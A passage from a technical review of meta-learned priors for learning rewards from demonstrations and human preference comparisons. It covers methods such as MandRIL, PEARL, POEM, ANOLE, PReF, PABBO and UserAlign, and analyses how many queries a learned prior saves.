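Xu and colleagues applied MAML to demonstrations before it was applied to comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and a flexible reward model can easily overfit when it has only a few demonstrations. Their algorithm, MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), meta-trains the starting weights of a network that predicts rewards from images.

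The inner loss assumes that an expert follows a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp[R(τ)], where R(τ) is its return. Its gradient with respect to the reward of each state-action pair is

(expected visits under the current reward model) − (visits in the demonstrations).

A gradient step therefore raises the reward of places that the expert visits more often than the model predicts, and lowers the reward of places that the expert visits less often. MandRIL has to solve a planning problem at every step to compute the expected visits, and the outer loop has to differentiate through the solution. The method requires the environment's dynamics to be known, and Xu and colleagues left unknown dynamics to future work.

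The first test of MandRIL was a navigation game seen from above. Each task used three of 100 possible objects, one as the goal and two as obstacles, and the expert also preferred some kinds of terrain to others. The agent saw demonstrations in one layout and had to act in another, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the route. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL had much lower regret than learning from scratch, which needed about 20 demonstrations to catch up. MandRIL also outperformed the other methods when the objects had never appeared in meta-training.

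The second test used first-person views of simulated houses, in which the agent had to find an object or location, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere else. Meta-training used 1,004 tasks. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that the agent completed after five demonstrations. "Familiar" houses appeared in meta-training, but with other combinations of objects and locations.

| Starting point | Familiar, carry | Familiar, find | New, carry | New, find |
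| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights (from scratch) | 42.4 | 87.9 | 48.1 | 89.9 |
| Ordinary pre-training | 37.3 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 91.0 |
| MandRIL without adaptation | 6.0 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

Ordinary pre-training on the same earlier tasks was worse than no pre-training at all, which is an example of negative transfer. MandRIL's starting point was a poor reward model by itself, but five demonstrations were enough to turn it into the best of the three. The gain was large for carrying objects and small for finding them, where learning from scratch already worked well. (The paper's overall success rates for MandRIL, 77.3% and 82.6%, are higher than these separate rates imply. The mix of tasks implied by the other rows would give about 72% and 80%.)

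### A latent task vector

Another approach summarises everything that varies between tasks in a short list of numbers, the latent task vector z. Large networks learn to interpret z during meta-training and then stay fixed, so the agent only has to infer z on a new task.

The best-known method of this kind is PEARL, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a landmark and a frequent benchmark. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, trained an encoder that reads the agent's experience c and outputs a Gaussian belief q(z | c), together with a policy that takes z as an extra input. Training minimises

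E[ℓ(T, z) + β · KL(q(z | c) ‖ N(0, I))],

where ℓ is the loss on task T for a z drawn from the encoder's belief. In PEARL, this is the error in predicting returns. The KL term measures how far the belief is from a standard Gaussian. It discourages the encoder from storing details that the task doesn't require, and it makes the standard Gaussian a sensible prior for a new task.

The encoder turns each step of experience into a Gaussian and multiplies the Gaussians together, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. The robot used the same arithmetic to update its belief about B after a numerical answer.

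On a new task, the agent draws a z from the prior, acts for a whole episode as if that z were correct, updates its belief with what it saw, and draws again from the updated belief. It adapts without gradient steps. On a set of simulated control tasks, PEARL required 20 to 100 times less experience for meta-training than earlier methods.

*Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that PEARL's Gaussian tends to blur different kinds of task together, a weakness it shares with a single Gaussian over rewards. The paper's method, ReMAP, uses a Dirichlet-process mixture instead, and its task vectors formed clearly separate clusters for each type of task.

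### POEM

PEARL's encoder needs rewards as input, so an agent that receives only comparisons on the new task cannot use it directly. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (2022) introduced the problem of inferring the task vector from preferences. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called POEM, which arranges the task vectors so that a comparison of two trajectories gives information about where the new task lies.

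Suppose task 0 is new, and tasks 1 and 2 each have a known best policy. POEM's encoder should place the tasks so that

S(z₀, z₁) ≥ S(z₀, z₂) exactly when task 1's policy does at least as well on task 0 as task 2's policy,

where S measures the similarity of two task vectors. If a person prefers the behaviour of task 1's policy, then the new task must be closer to task 1. Xu and Zhu proved that an encoder with this property exists.

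During meta-training, the agent can see the true rewards. The encoder and the networks that decode its output learn from four losses:

- **KL loss.** This keeps the task vectors close to a standard Gaussian, as in PEARL.
- **Reward loss.** A decoder must recover the task's true reward function from its vector.
- **Policy loss.** Another decoder must produce the best policy for the task from its vector.
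- **Preference loss.** The similarities must predict which of two other tasks' policies does better on a given task.

The preference loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula with similarities in place of returns. If task 1's policy does better on task 0, the loss is

−log{exp S(z₀, z₁) / [exp S(z₀, z₁) + exp S(z₀, z₂)]}.

On the new task, the agent starts with a set of candidate vectors. It picks two of them, z′ and z″, and a person compares the behaviour of the two corresponding policies. The agent then keeps the candidates that are more similar to the winner than to the loser, with some allowance for errors. It chooses the pair that minimises

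max(|Z′|, |Z″|),

where Z′ is the set of candidates that would remain if z′ won, and Z″ the set that would remain if z″ won. The rule therefore eliminates as many candidates as possible in the worst case, much as Sadigh and colleagues' volume removal does with reward weights.

For example, suppose the tasks differ only in how fast a robot should run, and the candidates are the whole-number speeds from 1 to 8. Comparing speeds 1 and 2 might eliminate only one candidate. Comparing 4 and 5 always eliminates four, and two more comparisons that each halve the remaining candidates identify the speed, provided the answers contain no errors. Comparing 1 and 8 would also eliminate four, so with error-free answers the rule ranks the two pairs equally, although most people would find 1 and 8 easier to judge.

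Xu and Zhu also proved a bound on how quickly the agent finds the right vector. If p₀ is the initial probability density of candidates at the correct vector, the density after k answers is at least

p₀ / {C₁ · (1/2)^k + C₂ · log[(1 + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε)]},

where ε limits the error in the answers and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Without errors, the bound doubles with every answer, and the candidates converge to the correct vector. With errors, the second term never shrinks, so the bound levels off. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 makes its final level about ten times lower. The proof assumes that meta-training has worked perfectly, so that the task vectors have the required order and the decoder always produces the best policy.

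The experiments used three families of simulated walking and running tasks and the MetaWorld ML10 robot-arm tasks. The agent adapted to each new task with at most ten comparisons. Xu and Zhu report a substantial improvement over the methods they compared it with. Ten comparisons is far fewer than the hundreds that Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated robot, but POEM's meta-training ran for one to three million steps in environments with visible rewards. The approach makes sense when the earlier tasks have visible rewards, for example in a simulator, and many new tasks will follow.

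*PrefO2O* (2026) makes no queries on the new task. It transfers a reward model and a latent space of preferences from earlier tasks, then generates its own preference labels by matching pairs of new trajectories to pairs from those tasks. Because it makes no queries, the agent gets no answers that could correct a bad match.

### Base rewards mixed for each person

When the tasks are different people's preferences, a simpler model may be enough. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same J base rewards. For person i, prompt x and response y,

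rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of J base rewards and λᵢ is the person's list of weights. Their method, PReF, learns the base rewards from comparisons by many people and then only has to find J weights for each new person.

PReF fits the base rewards and everyone's weights together by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of all the answers. Because the base rewards are multiplied by the weights, the search can get stuck in poor solutions. PReF therefore computes initial values from a table of the answers, with one row per person and one column per pair of responses. It uses a singular value decomposition, which approximates the table by a small number of underlying patterns. PReF then improves these values by gradient descent, with a penalty on large weights.

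The base rewards don't have to correspond to anything recognisable, such as "politeness" or "brevity". If one base reward is doubled and everyone's weight on it is halved, all the predictions stay the same. More generally, any invertible mixture of the base rewards gives the same predictions if the weights are adjusted to match.

For a new person, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and finds λ by ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. In tests with simulated users, five answers from a new person were enough for PReF to beat a standard reward model that treats everyone alike. Real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

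### Which variants give the agent a posterior?

Most acquisition functions require a measure of the agent's uncertainty as well as its best guess. A hierarchical Gaussian prior provides both directly. Its learned mean and covariance replace those of the vague prior, and the earlier formulas for variance, information gain and the value of information still apply.

MAML provides only a point estimate. To see what is missing, write the two correlated rewards as

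r(B) = 2u, r(C) = 2.4u + 1.8v,

where u and v are independent standard normal variables. These have the variances and the correlation given above. Now let u and v be the weights of a small reward model that starts at u = v = 0. If the answer about C is 3, one gradient step of size 1/9 on half the squared error moves u to 0.8, and the estimate of B rises to 1.6. This is exactly the Bayesian estimate, 4.8/9 × 3. MAML can therefore learn the correlation, but it doesn't store the variance of C. Before it asks, the agent cannot tell how likely C is to be above 1.875, so it has no way to work out that the question is worth 0.26.

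Xu and colleagues note that a few gradient steps from a learned starting point find the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on that point. This is exact for a linear model with Gaussian noise but a rough approximation for a deep network. To choose queries, an agent that uses MAML needs some other measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several adapted models.

PEARL gives a Gaussian posterior over the task vector, and the agent can sample from it to see how much the plausible policies differ. POEM's set of candidates serves the same purpose. PReF computes a confidence set for the new person's weights and scores a pair of responses by how much the predicted difference in reward could vary within that set. In all three methods, the uncertainty covers only the few numbers that the agent infers on the new task. The methods treat the encoder, decoders and base rewards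 as correct, so the agent can be confident but wrong about a person whose preferences these components cannot represent.

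## How should queries be chosen under a learned prior?

With a latent task vector, the agent only has to use a person's comparisons of trajectories to work out which of the plausible tasks it is facing. Questions that split the remaining tasks in half would identify the task quickly if every answer were right. But people make mistakes, and with only ten questions, one early wrong answer can rule out the correct task.

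### A guessing game with wrong answers

Ren, Liu and colleagues designed a query rule for this situation in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*. Their method, ANOLE ("Adaptation with Noisy OracLE"), meta-trains on tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards, which the agent can see during this stage. Each training task gets its own small Gaussian of task vectors, and the average of these Gaussians is the learned prior. The agent also learns a policy that takes a task vector as input, and a model that predicts how a person with a given task in mind would compare two trajectories. This preference predictor uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with learned scores in place of rewards.

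On a new task, the agent follows four steps:

1. It draws a set of candidate task vectors from the prior. Common kinds of task supply more candidates than rare ones.
2. It picks two recorded trajectories and asks which is better.
3. It checks which candidates predicted a different answer and adds one to their count of mismatches. It then returns to step 2 until it has used all its questions.
4. It acts according to the candidate with the fewest mismatches.

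Each question therefore divides the candidates by which answer they predict. This makes the problem a version of the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions, knowing that some answers may be false. ANOLE measures its progress with Berlekamp's volume, which Elwyn Berlekamp introduced in 1968.

Suppose the agent has K questions in total and wants to tolerate up to E wrong answers. After k answers, of which e contradict candidate z, the volume of z is

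vol(z) = C(K − k, 0) + C(K − k, 1) + … + C(K − k, E − e),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The volume counts the ways in which the remaining answers could turn out if z were the true task and the person made at most E mistakes overall. A candidate with more than E mismatches has a volume of zero.

With ten questions and up to two wrong answers, each candidate starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. If the first answer agrees with the candidate, up to two of the remaining nine may be wrong, so the volume becomes 1 + 9 + 36 = 46. If the first answer contradicts it, only one of the remaining nine may be wrong, so the volume becomes 1 + 9 = 10. The two volumes add up to 56 because a question divides the existing volume between its two possible answers. No question can therefore guarantee cutting the total by more than half.

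With 16 candidates, the total starts at 896. The table shows the total remaining after the first answer, depending on how many candidates predict each possible answer.

| Candidates predicting first / second answer | Volume after first answer | Volume after second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 / 8 | 448 | 448 |
| 12 / 4 | 592 | 304 |
| 16 / 0 | 736 | 160 |

ANOLE chooses the question whose worse outcome leaves the least volume, which here is the 8/8 split. In the last row, all the candidates predict the same answer, so the agent learns nothing about the task from it. The volume still falls to 736 because one fewer answer could still be wrong.

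ANOLE's advantage over ordinary binary search appears at the second question. After an 8/8 split, eight candidates have no mismatches and a volume of 46 each, and the other eight have one mismatch and a volume of 10 each. Suppose two possible questions both split the candidates without a mismatch evenly. The first also splits the candidates with a mismatch evenly, while those candidates all predict the same answer to the second. Binary search rates the two questions equally because it ignores candidates with a mismatch. ANOLE counts them because one may still be the true task, and it chooses the first question because that leaves a total volume of 224 whatever the answer, while the second could leave 256.

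Ren and colleagues choose the number of candidates so that ten perfect halvings would reduce the volume to 1, leaving only one candidate with few enough mismatches to be possible. Since 2¹⁰/56 is about 18.3, the agent draws 18 candidates. Searching all pairs of recorded trajectories would take too long, so the agent scores 100 random pairs and asks about the best one.

The volume doesn't reflect how much a mistake would matter. Two candidates that call for running in almost the same direction count as much as two that call for opposite directions, so the agent may use a query to distinguish tasks that it could treat alike.

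### The same prior with different rules

Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six benchmarks with simulated robots. The tasks within each benchmark differed in the robot's required direction, speed or destination. The agent could ask ten questions, and the oracle gave a wrong answer 20% of the time. ANOLE performed considerably better than binary search and random questions. All three used the same learned prior, policy and preference predictor, and only their method of choosing questions differed. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of a better query rule, but not the benefit of the prior itself.

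Binary search did as well as ANOLE when the oracle made no errors. Errors made both methods do worse, but binary search's performance fell much more, and the gap grew as the error rate rose. With 16 candidates and even splits, binary search is down to a single candidate after four answers. At an error rate of 20%, the chance that all four are right is only 41%.

No query rule could fully make up for that many errors. An answer that is wrong 20% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits of information, so ten answers carry at most 2.8 bits, while identifying one of 18 candidates takes about 4.2. There is also about a one in three chance that more than two of the ten answers are wrong, and ANOLE's volume allows for only two errors.

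How the agent learned from the answers mattered too. Ren and colleagues adapted PEARL so that its encoder inferred the task vector from comparisons instead of rewards. When both methods asked random questions, this version did worse than ANOLE's candidate counting.

ANOLE's advantage also depends on the kind of errors the oracle makes. In another test, the oracle followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it made mistakes mostly when two trajectories had similar returns. Most questions compared trajectories with clearly different returns, so the oracle made hardly any errors, and ANOLE, binary search and random questions performed about equally well. ANOLE is therefore most useful when people make careless mistakes on easy questions.

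In one trial, a human participant watched the robot's path on a flat map, saw an arrow for the assigned goal, and chose the better of two trajectories. The trial covered three tasks, with 20 runs of ten questions each. The participant was wrong 6.2% of the time, and ANOLE performed better than it had with the 20% oracle. At a 6.2% error rate, the chance of more than two mistakes in ten answers is about 2%, if mistakes are independent. But Ren and colleagues report only ANOLE's results in this trial, so we can't tell whether it chose better questions than binary search would have. The participant also had an assigned goal, and people who have to decide for themselves what they want may be less consistent.

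*Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) compares query rules under a learned prior. Its method, Meta-PO, stores models of earlier users' tastes in visual design and uses them to choose which designs to show a new user. In simulations, a two-step query rule ended with about 30% less regret on average than a rule called orthogonal exploration.

### Learning the rule itself

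Researchers wrote all of these query rules by hand. They can also train a neural network to choose queries by running it on many simulated tasks and rewarding queries that lead to good results. On a new task, the network takes the answers so far as input and outputs the next query almost immediately. Researchers call this amortisation because most of the computation happens once, during training. The training tasks serve as the prior, since the network learns from them what new tasks are likely to look like.

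Schrum, Connolly and colleagues (2020) gave an early example in *Meta-active Learning in Probabilistically-Safe Optimization*. They trained a recurrent network to estimate how much an action would improve a model of an unfamiliar system, such as a damaged aircraft. They tested it in simulations of aircraft and of electrical brain stimulation in rats, but not on preferences.

*PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to comparisons. It tries to find the option a person likes best, such as a type of sushi, by asking them to compare two options at a time. The usual method fits a Gaussian process to the answers and then searches for the next pair, so the person has to wait between questions. PABBO instead uses a transformer to score every candidate pair, based on the earlier pairs and answers, the number of questions asked and the total budget.

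The network is trained by reinforcement learning on simulated functions. After each query, its reward is the true value of the best option that has appeared in any query so far, and it is trained to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards over all its queries. It can therefore learn to choose queries that only help later, which the greedy rules described earlier cannot do. In a test with a one-dimensional function, a low discount factor led to faster early progress but worse later results. The network is also trained to predict the answers to other comparisons. Training starts with this prediction task alone, because the network can't choose good queries until it can infer the shape of a function from comparisons.

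On three standard test functions absent from its training data, PABBO found better options than choosing pairs at random or using any of five rules based on Gaussian processes. It was also about 12 times as fast as the fastest of those rules. It did best overall at choosing settings for machine-learning models, where the simulated comparisons came from recorded performance and the network had trained on similar problems.

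Its results on people's preferences were less impressive. Zhang and colleagues tested PABBO on a ranking of 85 candies, where it came second, and on ratings of 100 types of sushi, where it came third, with large variation between runs. For these tests, the network had trained only on artificial functions, so its prior contained nothing about how people's tastes tend to differ. The data also combined many people's opinions. The tests therefore don't show how well PABBO would adapt to one person after learning from others.

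PABBO needs a separate network for each number of features, and a network that compares every pair among 512 options must score about 130,000 pairs per question. Training also requires the true value of every option, although in one test PABBO performed reasonably well with only the options' ranking.

### Starting from a pretrained network

A network like PABBO has to learn how to interpret the answers and how to choose the next query. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these tasks in *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*. Their method, POLAR, starts from a network that others had trained to predict missing values in data tables. This network turns the data so far into a list of numbers for each candidate query. A much smaller network, the policy head, then computes each query's score from its list and the share of the budget that remains.

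This design relies on the fact that the best next query depends on past answers only through the agent's posterior and the number of queries left. The large network has already learned to summarise data for prediction, and its summary should contain much of the information in the posterior, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed.

During training, only the policy head learns from the rewards for good queries. The large network can adapt to the new kind of task, but only through training on prediction. When Huang and colleagues let the rewards change the large network too, performance fell sharply. In most of their experiments, they rewarded each query only for its immediate benefit, so POLAR learned a greedy rule. Planning ahead made a substantial difference in one additional task, where the system changed over time.

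POLAR's only test with preferences used a simulated shopper. Each query shows two baskets of three goods, and the shopper rates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much better one is than the other. The value of a basket with quantities c₁, c₂ and c₃ is

U = (w₁c₁^ρ + w₂c₂^ρ + w₃c₃^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the weights w say how much the shopper cares about each good and ρ says how easily one good can replace another. The agent has ten queries to learn these numbers and how strongly the shopper reacts to differences in value. If one basket is far better, the rating is close to 0 or 1 and reveals little about the size of the difference. If the contents of the two baskets are very different, the rating is noisier. A good query has to avoid both problems.

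After a million training samples, POLAR's queries gained more information than those of three earlier networks. The lower bound on information gained was 13.1 for POLAR and 12.3 for the best earlier network. With a tenth of the training, those two were about level, and when all the networks were fully trained, POLAR was only competitive with the strongest. Huang and colleagues also report that POLAR can match earlier networks with about 100 times less training, but that result comes from a task about locating hidden signal sources.

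### Telling the network about earlier people

These networks learn their prior during training and can't easily take in new information about a particular person. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced IMBUE, a network that can. IMBUE accepts either a stated prior for each unknown number or the questions and answers of earlier respondents. It condenses each earlier respondent's data into a single item, which a filter discards if it doesn't fit the new person's answers. The filter checks again after every answer, so it can change its decision.

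The filter has nothing to compare until the first answer, so IMBUE chooses the first question without using data from earlier respondents. An agent with an ordinary Bayesian prior could use that data from the first question onward.

Zhao and colleagues tested IMBUE on the same shopping task. "Similar" respondents had nearly the same preferences as the new shopper, and "unrelated" ones had preferences drawn at random. The table shows the information score after ten queries. ALINE is an earlier network with the same basic design as IMBUE.

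| Query rule | No earlier data | Five similar respondents | Five unrelated respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random queries | 9.05 | – | – |
| ALINE, with earlier data added only after training | 13.37 | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| ALINE, retrained to use earlier data | 13.19 | 13.52 | 12.23 |
| IMBUE without the filter | 13.39 | 13.99 | 12.97 |
| IMBUE | 13.46 | 13.93 | 13.14 |

Adding the earlier data to the input of an already trained network made its queries worse, even when the earlier respondents were nearly identical to the new shopper. The network had not been trained on such data and could not distinguish it from the new shopper's answers. Most of IMBUE's advantage comes from training on a mixture of similar and unrelated respondents and from the way it condenses the data. The filter added a little more protection against unrelated respondents.

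In this task, data from earlier respondents helped much less than choosing good questions. With no earlier data, IMBUE scored 4.4 points higher than random queries, and adding data from five respondents nearly identical to the new shopper raised its score by only another 0.5. A different network, RL-BOED, scored 14.34 without any earlier data, higher than IMBUE with those five respondents. Earlier data should help more when the agent has fewer than ten queries. In a separate task, a good stated prior helped IMBUE most in the early rounds.

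All the evidence that these learned rules choose good questions about preferences comes from simulated answers or existing datasets:

| Method | Tests with preferences | Other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network of Schrum and colleagues | None | Damaged aircraft, brain stimulation |
| PABBO (Zhang and colleagues) | Simulated comparisons, candy and sushi data | None |
| POLAR (Huang and colleagues) | Simulated shopper | Hidden signal sources, model settings, drug-like molecules |
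| IMBUE (Zhao and colleagues) | Simulated shopper | Hidden signal sources, unknown curves, simulated perception tests |

### A few questions for one user

Tests with real people are more common for language models, where the goal is often to match a response to one user's taste. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, did this without retraining the model. The model generates 20 responses to a user's question (or 40 images), and their method, UserAlign, finds the user's favorite by asking for a few comparisons. UserAlign assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the response.

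In each comparison, UserAlign pairs the best response under its current estimate of the user's weights with the response that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights that still fit the user's answers. Suppose a user asks what to cook and the current best response is a mild vegetable curry. If some plausible weights would put a spicy beef stew well ahead of the curry, and no other dish could lead by as much, UserAlign asks the user to compare the two. It stops when no response could beat the current best by more than a set margin.

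In theory, this rule finds a nearly best response with high probability, even if the user makes errors. In practice, it needs too many questions because each answer rules out few weights. Pădurean and colleagues instead treat every answer as correct and discard all weights that disagree with it. This is much faster but loses the guarantee. If two answers contradict each other, no weights remain, so the method stops and uses its best estimate. ANOLE can keep asking questions after a contradiction because it reserves some of its volume for errors.

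In a study with 960 participants, Pădurean and colleagues compared UserAlign with a method that asked about random pairs. Some participants played an assigned character, and others followed their own taste. At the end, participants chose between the selected response and the model's default one. The table shows how often they chose the selected response.

| Task | Whose taste | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs |
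| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food advice | Assigned character | 10 | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Food advice | Participant's own | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | Assigned character | 20 | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images | Participant's own | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

In all four settings, UserAlign did slightly better with half the comparisons than random pairs did with the full number. However, the standard errors are about three to four percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance in the setting closest to real use, which tested people's own taste in images.

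UserAlign has no learned prior. It starts again with every question, even for the same user, and has to learn about 64 features for text and 512 for images from at most 20 answers. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues that mixes base rewards for each person, has far fewer weights to learn because it takes the base rewards from earlier users. It can estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 answers. If z is the difference between two responses' base rewards, PReF chooses the pair with the highest

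√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

The sum runs over the questions so far, p is the predicted probability of the answer, β is a constant and I is the identity matrix. Each answer adds to H in the direction of its z, which lowers the score of similar questions. PReF finds the most uncertain direction and has the language model write two responses that differ along it, so it doesn't have to pick from existing responses. This is a form of query synthesis.

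The term βI means that PReF starts out equally uncertain about every weight, regardless of how much earlier users differed on it. Suppose users' weights have a variance of 4 on one base reward and 0.25 on another. With β = 1, a question about either scores 1 at first, so PReF favors neither. If H started from the inverse of those variances instead, the scores would be 2 and 0.5. The agent would then ask about the first base reward up to 15 times before turning to the second, if it predicted a tie each time.

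*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) introduces CODuel, a method that learns how preferences vary across people. CODuel serves simulated students one after another. Each student asks 24 questions, and for each question CODuel shows answers in two of six teaching styles and records which one the student prefers. It starts with no data and uses the finished sessions to learn a prior that is a mixture of several types of student.

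Here the student receives both of the answers being compared. If three styles are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.2 to a student, showing the best two loses only 0.1, while showing the best and the worst loses 0.8. Comparing very different styles may give CODuel more information, but the student has to read a poor answer. The agent's score counts the losses from both answers on every question, so it has to balance the information it would gain against the quality of the answers it shows.

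On three groups of new students, CODuel removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing random pairs. This was a little over half of what a similar method could achieve if it knew each student's preferences from the start. The random method learned nothing from earlier students or from the current one, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the prior and how much from choosing better pairs. A language model simulated all the students. Two of the researchers also judged which answers the described students would prefer. The model's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time.

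## How many queries does a learned prior save over learning from scratch?

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh report that training a reward model on earlier tasks can cut the number of queries for a new task by a factor of 20. They tested this with robot arms, against an agent that learned every task from scratch. The factor of 20 counts only queries about the new task, so a full comparison also has to include the labels used to train the prior.

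### Learning from scratch with PEBBLE

The agent that started from scratch used PEBBLE, the algorithm behind the B-Pref tests. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed PEBBLE to learn more from each answer. While first exploring, the agent receives an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already seen. Later, whenever the reward model changes, the agent recalculates the rewards for all its past experience so it can keep learning from old data.

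With 1,400 answers from an oracle, PEBBLE matched an agent that could see the true reward on three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with only 50 answers of their own. Some robot-arm tasks took tens of thousands of oracle answers, so a prior could save many more queries there.

### Pre-training on ten tasks

Hejna and Sadigh used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, pushes blocks and does similar chores. They used MAML to pre-train a reward model on comparisons from ten tasks, then tested it on six others. On a new task, the agent repeats four steps:

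1. It draws ten times as many random pairs of clips as it needs and asks about those on which its three reward models disagree most. (In the first round, it asks about random pairs.)
2. It resets the reward models to their pre-trained weights.
3. It adapts them to all the answers about this task so far, using at most 40 of MAML's gradient steps. If they still fit the answers poorly, it continues with ordinary training.
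4. It trains its policy on the new rewards until the next round.

The reset matters because without it, the agent would continue from where the last round ended and lose MAML's starting point. Hejna and Sadigh tested a version without the reset, which generally beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method.

The pre-trained agent received between 200 and 2,500 oracle answers per task, a twentieth as many as PEBBLE originally used. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all the tasks. On every task except pressing a button, it eventually did as well as an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of answers, and with 20 times as many it did no better than the pre-trained agent.

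The true saving could be larger or smaller than 20-fold. When Hejna and Sadigh halved the budgets, the pre-trained agent did nearly as well on three of the six tasks, which suggests a saving of about 40-fold on those tasks. But they ran PEBBLE at only two budgets, the small one and one 20 times as large, so it might have succeeded with a budget in between.

They also ran PEBBLE without its exploration phase, which they had found made little difference for robot arms. Exploration does help with walking and running, so their one running task probably overstates the benefit of the prior. In that task, the simulated robot HalfCheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second. The method pre-trained on ten other speeds needed only about 100 answers, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000.

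*Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a student project by Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), rebuilt the pre-training stage. MAML, the simpler Reptile and a mixture of the two predicted preferences about equally well. The students trained no policies and had no reward model that started from scratch, so the project doesn't test how many queries a learned prior saves.

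### A real arm and real people

Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real robot arm. An oracle answered 200 queries for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block. The table shows the average final distance from the goal, in metres.

| Task | Pre-trained | PEBBLE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach, first goal | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| Reach, second goal | 0.056 | 0.129 |
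| Push, first goal | 0.188 | 0.280 |
| Push, second goal | 0.056 | 0.173 |

The pre-trained method came closer to the goal in all four cases, but none of the averages met Hejna and Sadigh's threshold for success, which was ending within 0.025 metres of the goal for reaching and 0.05 metres for pushing. The results for the first pushing goal also varied so much that the difference there could be due to chance.

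In the trials with people, the two clips in a query chosen by disagreement often looked identical to the person answering, since they might differ only slightly in the robot's joint angles. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip queries, counted skipped queries towards the budget, and chose the first half of the queries at random in the Meta-World tasks.

The prior also made the queries easier to answer. The pre-trained reward already favoured touching and moving objects, so the robot soon produced behaviours that a person could tell apart. Late in training on the window task, one of the pre-trained agent's queries showed a closed window and an open one, while a PEBBLE query showed two arm positions that were hard to distinguish. In both Meta-World tasks, the person skipped fewer of the pre-trained agent's queries and answered more of them correctly.

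With 64 human answers, PEBBLE could not learn to close the window at all. With 100, it made some progress on closing a door, because it could slam the arm into the door instead of using the handle. Both results are based on answers from one person who knew the field well, with two runs per method. In a simpler task, moving a two-jointed arm to a target, four people each gave 48 answers to each method, and the pre-trained agent did better for all four. The pre-trained agent's performance began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

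### Counting the earlier labels

Suppose pre-training uses P labels, a new task takes Q answers from scratch, and it takes q answers with the prior. Each new task then saves Q − q answers, so the prior pays for itself after

P / (Q − q)

new tasks. The appendix to Hejna and Sadigh's paper gives the numbers for Meta-World. They created 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, for instance by moving the objects, and labelled 6,000 comparisons for each variation. P is therefore 10 × 25 × 6,000 = 1.5 million. The table takes Q to be 20 times q, the larger budget they gave PEBBLE.

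| New task | q | Q | Answers saved | Tasks needed to pay off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close a window or a door | 200 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 395 |
| Unlock a door or press a button | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 158 |
| Open a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweep an object into place | 2,500 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 32 |

For an even mix of the six tasks, the prior breaks even after about 97 tasks, when it has saved as many answers as it took to learn. The ratio of Q to q is the same in every row, but the prior breaks even much sooner on hard tasks because it saves more answers on each one. Reducing q further hardly helps. If closing a window took 100 answers instead of 200, the prior would break even after 385 such tasks instead of 395.

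This calculation assumes that every label takes equal effort, but here a program computed the pre-training labels from known reward functions with almost no effort. If a label for an earlier task takes less than 1/395 as much effort as an answer about the new one, the prior saves more effort on the first window than pre-training required. If people had to supply both kinds of label, 1.5 million comparisons at five seconds each would take one person about 2,100 hours, roughly a working year.

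Computed labels require someone to write reward functions for the earlier tasks, which is the work that reward learning is meant to avoid. Meta-World also came with scripted expert policies, which supplied most of the recorded behaviour for pre-training. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that if policies for the earlier tasks already exist, they can be used to label comparisons without reward functions. For a door-opening task, a clip from the door-opening policy would be labelled as better than a clip from any other policy.

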